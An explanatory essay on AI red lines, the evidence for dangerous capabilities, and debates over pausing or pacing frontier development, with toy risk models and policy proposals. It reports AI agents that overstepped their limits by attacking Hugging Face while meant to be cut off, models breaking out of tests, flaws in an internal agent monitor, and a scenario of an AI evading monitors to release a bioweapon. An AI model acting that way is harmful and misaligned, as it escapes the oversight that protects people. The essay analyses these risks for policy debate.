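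Companies' own evidence can also be poor. In February, when Anthropic was deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its research threshold, it asked 16 employees whether the model could replace a junior colleague within three months. A commenter on *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* says that 11 answered no and five answered yes or probably, and that the company then went back to question only those five. The follow-up could therefore correct only overestimates of the model. METR found that Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the model posed very little risk, because later tests supported that conclusion. In a May review, it warned that the company was overlooking how much AI might speed up research before automating it completely, and by November METR believed that this speed-up was happening.

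Better measurement would resolve some of these disputes. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Disputes about what counts

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a system has crossed a line, because a line may refer to an ability, an action or a harm. The Beijing statement mostly forbids abilities, Russell's rule forbids actions, and many people would count only serious harm. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were able to attack a company and did so, but the harm was modest. Someone who reads the line as a ban on seriously harmful attacks can consistently deny that the agents crossed it, while someone who reads it as a ban on the ability may think AI systems crossed it months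 earlier, on the practice network.

Safeguards cause a similar disagreement. Under an if-then commitment, a company can report that its model may have reached the biological weapons threshold and still say it has kept its word, because the promised protections are in place. The Beijing statement forbids systems able to cause certain harms and makes no exception for those that refuse to. A supporter of the companies' approach can reply that the relevant system is the product people use, including its filters, and that this product cannot help most novices even if the underlying model could.

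That reply holds only if the filters are running. OpenAI believes the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, but the agents were running inside the company without them. The most capable models spend months inside a company before the public can use them, often in tests that require weaker safeguards. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has since fixed the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. Safeguards on public products are therefore not enough to show that a dangerous ability is under control.

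### What the absence of catastrophe proves

Some sceptics think the best evidence that models have not crossed a dangerous line is that nobody has used a chatbot to start a pandemic. Past warnings give them some support. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a small and now primitive language model, because it feared misuse. It released the full model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and no disaster followed.

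But a short period without a rare event is weak evidence about how rare it is. If models have been able to help with biological weapons for 18 months, and attacks happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−1.5λ). This falls below 5 per cent only if λ is greater than 2, so the record rules out only rates above two attacks a year with 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were one attack every ten years, which could kill millions of people, there would still be an 86 per cent chance of having seen none so far.

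The lack of major recorded harm is better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. If current models made it easy for any angry teenager to shut down a hospital, somebody would probably have noticed a large rise in such attacks. The record is therefore evidence against these abilities being both widespread and easy to use already, but it is very weak evidence about a few skilled attackers or an unusual accident. The incidents of 2026 also show that luck and weak targets can hide a problem. If the maintainer had accepted Mythos 5's code, the harm might have been much greater, even though the model's behaviour would have been the same.

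### Do lines matter if people keep passing them?

In 2022 the German novelist Karl von Wendt published an essay called *Where are the red lines for AI?* He imagined drafting a global law against dangerous AI and asked what it should forbid. He argued that people don't need a law to stop them from eating mushrooms they can't identify, because everyone understands that the risk far outweighs the benefit. A shared understanding of what makes an AI system dangerous might restrain developers in the same way. He expected grey areas instead of a sharp boundary, and wanted researchers to map them.

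He also rejected human-level intelligence as the boundary, because a system that was superhuman at strategy and persuasion might help start a nuclear war even if it could not recognise a picture. He did not think cutting a system off from the internet made it safe, just as dynamite is dangerous even with no match beside it. The 2026 incidents support this view, because the agents at OpenAI were supposed to be cut off.

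*Smokey, This is not ’Nam* appeared about three and a half years later and argued that the industry had passed most of the plausible red lines without stopping. People once proposed that AI agents should not act freely online, but companies now sell agents that do, and some let users turn off requests for approval. In February 2026 Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed private messages, more than 6,000 owners' email addresses and over a million credentials. According to the paper, each new capability leads to an argument about definitions while companies keep releasing products.

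The post mentions an idea from a 2017 essay about fire alarms by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He described a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two other people, who were working for the experimenters, ignored it. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that there would be no equivalent alarm for advanced AI. Schelling's focal points depend on the same kind of shared knowledge, which a threshold does not provide if people can dispute whether it has been crossed.

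One commenter thought the post mistook good test results for danger. The commenter argued that AI has improved through many small steps and that doing well on benchmarks is very far from threatening humanity. On this view, no clear line between the two will appear by default, and people should prepare to respond to warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that reveal a danger before a catastrophe. The post's author replied that models had repeatedly developed the predicted abilities, that people had fixed the risks only afterwards, and that this is dangerous even when progress is steady.

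Von Wendt replied that he had never meant to list specific lines. He saw the failures as a reason to draw better lines and enforce them, and compared giving up on red lines to deciding that criminal law is unnecessary because somebody committed a murder. The author agreed that enforced lines would be valuable, but argued that every ignored line weakens the next one. If dozens of people died in an attack that AI had made possible, the public might see it as just another crossed red line.

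They again disagreed partly about what a line is. Von Wendt wanted rules for developers, such as how much compute they may use and which tests they must run, so that any violation would come before anyone is hurt. The lines in the post are mostly events or abilities. A regulator can enforce a testing rule as soon as a developer skips a test, but it may take months to agree that a model has acquired an ability.

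The post appeared before the summer of 2026, and the events of that summer partly support both sides. The Hugging Face incident led to changes. OpenAI tightened the security of its research systems, the UK institute stopped leaving internet access on by default in its cyber tests after its own incident, and Amodei began calling for slower development. These responses followed break-ins that affected real organisations, although the practice-network result in April had shown much of the same ability three months before the agents used it on a real company.

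## Should development stop until the danger is understood?

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, thinks AI development should stop because slowing down would not be enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the edge of the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see his own hand. He had earlier likened Amodei's call for slower development to slowing to 50 km/h, but he changed the figure to 85 after Amodei offered a waiting period of 14 days.

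Whether slowing down helps a driver depends on how far he can see. On dry asphalt, a driver who takes a second to react needs about 65 metres to stop from 90 km/h and about 26 metres from 50 km/h. If he can see 30 metres ahead, slowing to 50 km/h lets him stop in time for an obstacle he sees. If he can see only one metre, he has to stay below 4 km/h, and driving is no faster than walking.

### A model of the fog

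Suppose AI capability runs along a scale from 0 to 100, the danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere on it, and developers have reached 60 unharmed. The danger point must then lie in the remaining 40 units. If developers move to 70, they have a 10 in 40, or 25 per cent, chance of crossing it.

Taking smaller steps does not by itself change the total risk. If developers take five steps of 2 units, their chances of surviving each one are 38/40, 36/38, 34/36, 32/34 and 30/32. These multiply to 30/40, so the risk is still 25 per cent.

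Small steps help if developers can learn between them. Suppose they examine the next 2 units before each step, and if the danger point is there, they notice it half the time and stop. The risk of the five steps then falls to 12.5 per cent. Developers who move 10 units at once have examined only the first 2, so their risk is 22.5 per cent.

Developers must also act on the warnings they notice. If a warning comes with probability w and they heed it with probability h, the risk of the five steps is 25 × (1 − wh) per cent. If both probabilities are one half, the risk is about 19 per cent. If either is zero, the risk is 25 per cent, the same as for a single leap.

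*Stop AI Now*, an essay in favour of stopping, acknowledges that there may be no cliff. If the chance of there being no cliff was 50 per cent at the start, reaching 60 unharmed raises it to 71 per cent and lowers the risk of moving to 70 to about 7 per cent. The risk falls below 1 per cent only for someone who was at least about 91 per cent sure at the start that there was no cliff. Someone only moderately sceptical therefore still has good reason to worry if the possible harm is human extinction.

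Amodei (2026) rejects another assumption, that the danger point stays where it is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends heavily on how people build and govern it. In the model, safety work would push the danger point further away. If it moves 1 unit for every 2 units developers advance, developers who go from 60 to 70 reach it only if it was originally between 60 and 65. Their risk is 12.5 per cent even if they get no warnings. This is a good reason to go slowly if safety work does move the danger point, but developers cannot measure that directly either.

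### Do warnings come, and do people heed them?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) doubts that tests can give enough warning. He points out that a company must build a model and let its own staff use it before they can test it, so the company can check for danger only after it has taken the risk. If a model were dangerously good at manipulating people, the testers would be the first people it could manipulate.

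Still, warnings did come in 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did limited damage but convinced some people whom years of argument had not. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes finding the case for extinction risk intellectually convincing since 2022 but not really feeling it until the incident. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up was less dramatic, but Ajeya Cotra thought it told people much more about AI risk than the attack did, according to *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026).

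People do not always act on clear warnings. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching *Challenger* in cold weather because the rubber seals might fail. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but every safe return had made the damage seem more acceptable. AI companies could make the same mistake by treating each incident that doesn't end in catastrophe as proof that their precautions are good enough.

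The companies responded to the events of 2026, for example by tightening security, but none of the leading ones stopped. Häggström calculates that a 14-day wait, repeated over six generations of models, would gain at most 84 days. Amodei hopes for longer waits if rivals accept them too. In the model's terms, people heeded the warnings somewhat, and nobody knows if that will be enough.

### The precautionary principle

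The demand to stop until people understand the danger is a form of the *precautionary principle*, which environmental lawyers have debated for decades. The weak form of the principle is that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to the weak form, but it leaves open how much precaution to take, so it could justify a 14-day wait as easily as a ban.

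In its strong form, the principle forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe enough. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature comes close to this. Under the charter, an activity that may seriously harm nature should not go ahead until people fully understand its possible effects.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but exposes them to the disease. A government that bans nuclear power may end up with more coal smoke. If every choice carries some risk that people do not fully understand, the principle rules out all of them. Sunstein thought it seems to give clear advice only because people focus on one danger and overlook the others.

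*Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) argues that people are slow to adopt self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving, even though the cars could save tens of thousands of lives a year. Caution about a new machine therefore prolongs the harm from an old one. *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* (Wittasek, 2026) retells a thought experiment that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi used with first-year law students. An evil god offers a gift that will make life more pleasant, in exchange for a thousand young lives a year. Nearly all the students refused. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the car, which was killing about 55,000 Americans a year at the time.

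Car deaths happen in separate crashes, so governments could count them and respond over decades with seat belts, speed limits and better roads. Nobody could learn this way if the most feared kind of AI caused human extinction. Sunstein himself supported special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm.

The economic case for such precautions is that waiting keeps a choice open. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. It is worth $100 million if it is safe and loses $1 billion if it is not. If people go ahead now, the expected gain is $45 million (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000). If they study it for a year first, the delay reduces the value of a safe project to $90 million. If the study is certain to reveal any danger, they will drop an unsafe project, so the expected gain is $85.5 million (0.95 × 90). If the study cannot reveal a danger,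 the expected gain is only $35.5 million. Studying first is better than going ahead now if the study has more than a 19 per cent chance of revealing a danger that exists.

This is a much better argument for a pause than the strong principle, but it depends on what people would learn during the pause. It also assumes that nothing irreversible happens while they wait. That may be false if patients die in the meantime, or if a dictatorship uses the time to gain a lasting advantage.

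### The case for stopping

The computer scientist Bill Joy made an early case for stopping in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in 2000. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) and robotics. All three might produce things that copy themselves, and a small group might be able to use them without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. Joy called for *relinquishment*, giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

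The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for any other country, which helped bring about the 1972 treaty banning them. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme. The United States could stop alone because it had nuclear weapons and did not consider biological ones very useful. The example suggests that a country can stop on its own, but it gives much less reason to expect that its rivals will follow.

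None of the disasters Joy feared has happened. Critics can fairly cite this as a reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but it proves little about how likely rare events are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most uncompromising case for stopping in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot choose an AI system's goals precisely because they train the system instead of designing it. A superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people at almost everything, would therefore probably pursue goals that nobody intended. It could kill people without hating them, simply because it needed the same resources. They want an international treaty that bans building such a system and requires supervision of even small collections of advanced chips. They suggest a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024.

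They also give a reason to doubt that small steps would help. Researchers can practise on weak systems, but their methods have to work the first time on a system that could defeat everyone. A weak system may behave well because it has no chance of winning, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a strong one would behave. If they are right, warning signs are least reliable just before systems become strong enough to win. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence against this, because systems that could not take over the world misbehaved openly, and people learned from them. But more capable systems might hide such behaviour.

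A broader group signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies. The signatories, who include Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. People can sign the statement without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of disaster, and without objecting to AI that reads X-rays or writes software. But the ban would still need a line, because somebody would have to decide which models come too close to superintelligence.

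Häggström's ethical argument also does not require certainty. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping over a rising drawbridge, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger declines. Häggström acknowledges that a new AI model may do far more good than saving five minutes, but he thinks its developers have an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver does. They cannot calculate the odds, they put everyone on Earth at risk, and they have not asked for permission. He wants informed voters to decide through elections rather than requiring each person's consent, since giving everyone a veto would halt nearly all new technology.

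He also warns against judging models one at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had said he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance that AI development leads to extinction, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström points out that if companies accepted a 2 per cent risk for every release, the risks would accumulate. The chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98^n, which falls below one half at the 35th release. This calculation assumes that every release adds a new 2 per cent risk. In the model of the fog, a release that is no more capable than its predecessors covers ground already crossed and adds no risk. The warning therefore applies best to the few releases each year that advance the frontier.

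In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) gives most weight to the difference in harm between regulating too much and regulating too little, and thinks the harm from too much is minuscule by comparison. She also doubts that people would forget to restart a technology that could do so much good. She compares worrying about this to being on fire and refusing to be put out for fear of never being warm again.

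### The case against stopping

Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks AI will bring great benefits, that people can build it safely, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI can turn out well without arguing for it. Amodei does list measures that reduce the risk, such as careful training and looking inside models to see what they are doing, but listing them does not show that they are enough. Häggström notes that in 2023 Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

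The argument about authoritarian rivals is stronger against a country that stops alone than against an agreement to stop together. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. That is reasonable, but it answers the argument only if they also believe that AI might destroy it. A government that expects AI to be powerful and obedient would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, and could claim to have stopped while continuing in secret.

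Other opponents think the danger is too speculative to justify stopping. In November 2026 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published answers from about 50 researchers on how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of human control, before 2050. The answers varied enormously. Häggström (2026), in *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra*, reports that one computer scientist put the risk at zero because nobody had clearly shown that AI systems can deliberately evade safeguards, hide their intentions or act beyond human control. Häggström, who gave one of the three highest answers, thinks the Hugging Face incident showed that they can do much of this. In any case, a lack of proof does not make the probability zero, just as a football team may win on Monday even if nobody has shown that it can.

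In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) gives a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that AI could kill everyone but sees no realistic way for this to happen within three years. He thinks the most likely route is an AI system that evades the other systems monitoring it for long enough to do something disastrous, such as release a biological weapon. Companies can reduce this risk by spending more on monitoring or by delaying when something looks wrong. They need a comfortable lead to do either, and a pause by the leaders would use it up. If he is right about the three years, stopping now would use time that might be more useful later. But METR's finding about faster research makes such forecasts harder to rely on.

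Some critics suspect a commercial motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that leading companies were using safety concerns to get rules that would keep out competitors. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. A general freeze would suit a company whose models are already the best, since it could keep selling them while nobody caught up. A pause by the leaders alone would instead help their challengers. The objection is a reason to check whom a proposed limit would bind, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

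The final objection is that a pause might never end. In the pseudonymous LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI advances so quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and that if a pause frightened them away, the money might not return for a very long time. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

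Biologists resumed work on recombinant DNA within about two years, but American regulators approved no new nuclear power plants for construction between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand were major reasons. A long interruption to AI is therefore more plausible than Grace suggests. But people kept the knowledge needed to build reactors and eventually built them again. Even a 30-year delay would be a smaller loss than extinction, so this objection is strong only for someone who thinks the risk of extinction is quite low.

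### Should one company stop alone?

Without a general agreement, a company that takes the danger seriously must decide whether to stop while its rivals continue. The blogger Scott Alexander started a debate about this in the autumn of 2026 with his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the name he used for the view that worried companies must stop whatever their rivals do, that worried employees should resign even from safety jobs, and that worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own.

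Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. Every alternative falls under Plan C. As Vitalik Buterin describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), companies that care about safety race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become extremely dangerous, they pause together and use the lead to make one system as safe as possible. They release it at the last moment before careless rivals catch up. Stopping today would lose these companies their lead, and they would have fewer people to use it well if their most cautious employees left.

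In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the world should prepare for Plan A to fail, and considers this Alexander's best point. But he does not think every person or group has to prepare for both outcomes, since some can campaign for a stop while others work on safety inside companies. He expects that reasonable versions of SURA would help even Plan C on balance, though he is unsure. He also thinks people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue.

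Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that Plan C comes down to the belief that "we are the good guys" and should therefore go faster, though he says he has only medium confidence in his own view. Alexander once distinguished weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, from weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin places Plan C in the second group, because any developer can believe that it is the responsible one. Häggström's account of how the companies began supports him, since each attempt to put AI in safer hands added another competitor. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI.

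In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) reports that Alexander replied that his first choice is still a pause by everyone, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about safety. He accepted that these companies might fail to agree. The two sides are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, and they differ mainly about what a careful company should do when companies can't agree to pause.

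Whether a careful company lowers the risk of catastrophe by dropping out of the race depends partly on how likely its example is to persuade the others to stop. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent if the company keeps racing, 25 per cent if it drops out and the others continue, and 5 per cent if everybody stops. Suppose also that nobody else will stop unless this company does. If its example has a probability q of persuading the others, dropping out leaves a risk of 5q + 25(1 − q) per cent, which is below 20 when q is greater than 25 per cent. If the others are much more careless, so that the risk is 40 per cent when they continue without the company, q has to be above 57 per cent.

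These figures are invented, but they show why the careful company's opinion of itself matters so much. The safer it thinks it is than its rivals, the better its excuse for continuing. It also has a financial interest in believing that it is safer.

Plan C needs a substantial lead as well. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) estimates that Anthropic may end up with less than a month to spend on safety before others catch up. That would be very little time to solve a problem researchers have worked on for years. But a short lead also weakens the case for Anthropic stopping alone, because other developers would overtake it within a month.

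Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. This principle is appealing, and it doesn't depend on a calculation like the one above. But if rivals would reach the same point a few weeks later, one company stopping would delay the destruction only slightly, unless its example changed what the rivals did.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a form of pause that avoids much of the difficulty. He argues that one company could announce that it has stopped work on new capabilities, define the pause to suit its own organisation, and invite others to join. Its staff would move to safety research and to improving existing products. If the others did not follow, the company would resume work on new capabilities.

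In the calculation above, suppose that the company loses only part of its lead if its pause fails, and that the risk rises from 20 to 21 per cent. Pausing is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 6 per cent chance of persuading the others, so it can be worthwhile even if the company expects it to fail.

Promising to pause only once others do looks even safer, but Irving does not think companies would find this easier to accept. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence of what their rivals were doing or planned to do, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A public pause at least gives rivals something definite to respond to, but they may prefer to wait for it to end, just as the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments left the expensive contributions to one another.

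Employees face a similar choice. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Craig Scott, 2026) reports that Bengio has written an open letter asking workers at frontier companies to consider leaving. Alexander fears that the most careful people would go first. Mowshowitz answers that resignations with a public warning clearly do draw attention to the danger. Both effects are plausible and probably vary from person to person. A well-known scientist who resigns can make the news, while the only engineer checking a company's monitoring system may do more good by staying.

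### What evidence could justify resuming?

Anyone who wants to stop development until the danger is understood should be able to say how we would know when it is. Otherwise a temporary stop becomes permanent without anyone deciding it should. Häggström, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, accepts either an open-ended moratorium or one that lasts until there are guarantees. The signatories of the superintelligence statement want scientific consensus and public support first.

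Consensus is a demanding condition, since the 50 or so researchers who answered *Svenska Dagbladet* could not agree even roughly on the size of the danger. Choosing the judges and the tests before the pause begins could make the condition more practical. That would prevent supporters of resuming from lowering the standard out of impatience and opponents from raising it each time somebody met it.

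A guarantee is an even more demanding standard, and the physicists who calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere did not give one. Häggström notes that their written report, dated the year after the first test, ended by calling further work "highly desirable". He finds similar caution in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The company released the model in 2023 after concluding that it was "probably" not yet able to replicate by itself. The physicists were in a much better position, because they knew which reaction they feared and could calculate how much energy it would lose. AI developers have no such calculation, so they would have to rely on experiments.

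A lack of accidents during a pause in development would prove very little, because nobody can find out what more capable models would do without building them. Evidence that warnings had become reliable would be more useful. Researchers can test this by deliberately training models to have hidden goals and asking other people to find those goals. In 2025 Anthropic trained one such model and gave it to four teams of investigators, and three of them discovered its goal.

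If investigators later found the hidden danger planted in each of 59 models, they could be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 5 per cent of dangers of that kind. If they did as well on real dangers and everyone heeded their warnings, the risk of moving from 60 to 70 in small steps would fall from 12.5 per cent to 1.25 per cent, which is still slightly worse than the odds on the drawbridge. Real dangers may also be harder to find than planted ones, particularly if a model detects the investigation.

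Researchers could do much of this work without building anything more capable, because today's models already break out of tests and attack the wrong targets. If a method can't reliably find or prevent such behaviour in a current model, developers don't need a stronger model to learn that the method is inadequate. If it does work, they can find out whether it also works on a stronger model only by building one. Research during a pause could therefore justify a small next step, but it could not show in advance that every later step would be safe.

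Bengio told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody has a crystal ball and that governments should invest in seeing through the fog, according to the record on openparliament.ca. This advice is useful whether or not development stops. A pause would allow more time for that work, but if nobody improved the tests in the meantime, developers would face the same 25 per cent when they started again.

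## Can the pace of development be limited instead?

A speed limit doesn't require anybody to know where the danger point is. The argument for one assumes only that safety work takes time and that companies are leaving too little time for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers need six months to learn how to check each important new ability, and that companies produce a new one every three months. The researchers then fall behind by two abilities a year. If companies slow down to one every six months, the backlog stops growing, even though nobody knows which ability is dangerous.

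Whoever sets the limit still has to know roughly how long the safety work takes, and the proposals range from 14 days to nine months. The extra time also helps little unless warnings appear and developers heed them. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with security and slower when progress threatens to overwhelm institutions. He prefers this to a pause, which he thinks could leave everyone in a worse position when development resumes. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

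### How pacing became a mainstream proposal

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Two months later, their employers took up the idea. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a dire warning about the danger to humanity. Amodei then published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development.

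Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He did not think the steps had to happen strictly in that order.

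Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. President Trump also objected, and his administration did not want to lose the American lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

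In November, Amodei outlined a possible American law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. Anthropic adopted its 14-day waiting period as an experiment, without waiting for the law. It also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

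### The waiting period

Amodei objects to treating recursive self-improvement as something a company either does or doesn't do. For years, companies have used AI models to make their chips' calculations more efficient and to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor, which would build the next, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

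He would draw a line between these extremes by imposing a delay. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the delay substantially. In the meantime, the company could study the model, and this rule would not stop it from selling the model to customers.

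Requiring each model to wait before it helps build the next limits how quickly improvements can build on one another. A 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, and a 14-day wait allows at most 26. A short wait matters little while people still do much of the work. If a generation takes 180 days, a 14-day wait makes it only 8 per cent longer. But if AI cut the work to seven days, the same wait would triple the total to 21 days.

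To check compliance, an inspector would need to know when training ended, whether the model was a significant advance, and what the staff used it for during the wait. A company could try to get around the rule on each point. It could use unfinished versions of the model for months before declaring training complete. If the rule applied to a rise of five points on an ability index, the company could build two models, each three points better than the last. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every model with the last one that had completed a wait. It would be harder to notice if the company used a new model to write training material for an older one, then put the older model back to work on research.

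The company could also do the forbidden work on computers that nobody is monitoring. Lifland (2026) therefore argues, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, that even a rule about when to use a model requires a reliable account of how all the company's chips are being used.

### What would 84 days buy?

Häggström calculates that six generations of models at 14 days each would gain 84 days. He assumes that after six generations, Anthropic would no longer be able to stop its AI from improving further and taking control of the world. He suspects that six may be a gross overestimate. With three generations, the gain would be 42 days.

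He also assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that no unused discoveries accumulate and speed up the work afterwards. But Anthropic's staff can keep working with the previous model. If research goes half as fast with the old model as it would with the new one, a 14-day wait delays progress by only seven days, and six waits delay it by 42. The delay is even shorter if the company would have spent some of those days testing the model anyway.

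The sum also leaves out other companies. If a rival is 30 days behind Anthropic and doesn't wait, it will reach the same point 30 days after Anthropic would have without any waits. The world therefore gains at most 30 days, however long Anthropic waits.

On Häggström's assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days under a law that covered every company would gain 360 to 540 days, or 180 to 270 days if research continued at half speed during the waits. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His proposed law would gain that much time only on fairly generous assumptions, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait falls far short of it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that he said the voluntary wait could grow over time. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model is already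 half as long as all six 14-day waits together.

### Longer lags and freezes

Other proposals would hold models back for much longer. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a deployment lag as a rule that a company may do AI research only with models at least a certain number of months old, or with models no more capable than those. Amodei's waiting period is a short lag of this kind. Under a *freeze*, no model above a fixed level of capability may do AI research, however old it is.

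In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested a lag of perhaps nine months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks only about a fifth as long as the newest model can, while a 14-day-old model can handle tasks about 8 per cent shorter. The nine-month lag would also delay companies' reliance on models capable of sabotaging AI research or of training their successors to share their goals.

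An auditor could check a model's age fairly easily, but would find it harder to tell whether an employee who asked the newest model for help with code was doing AI research. An internal lag also doesn't stop outsiders from using the newest public model for research and selling the results back to its developer. A lag that covered customers too would prevent this, but they would have to wait nine months for the model.

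### Compute caps

A compute cap limits the computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable. A cap on a single training run weakens as methods improve, so Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's total computing power that goes to capability research. This includes running experiments, preparing training data, training stronger models and running AI agents that help with any of these tasks. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capability research and 19 per cent to serve customers.

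They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", meaning runaway self-improvement, by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, so they want governments to use that time to adopt a more lasting policy.

A formula by Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough idea of how much a cap would slow research. Tadepalli (2026) uses it in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

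speed of progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If a cap cuts the computing power available for research from 64 to 15 per cent of a company's total, and the amount of research labour, human or AI, stays the same, progress slows to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52 per cent of its former speed. If AI does all the research and runs on the same capped computing power, research labour falls by the same proportion and progress slows to 23 per cent. A cap would therefore slow a company more if it relied more on AI researchers. Tadepalli argues that growth in Anthropic's research compute explains much of the company's recent acceleration. AI would then be responsible for less than half of that acceleration, instead of the 80 per cent that METR estimated.

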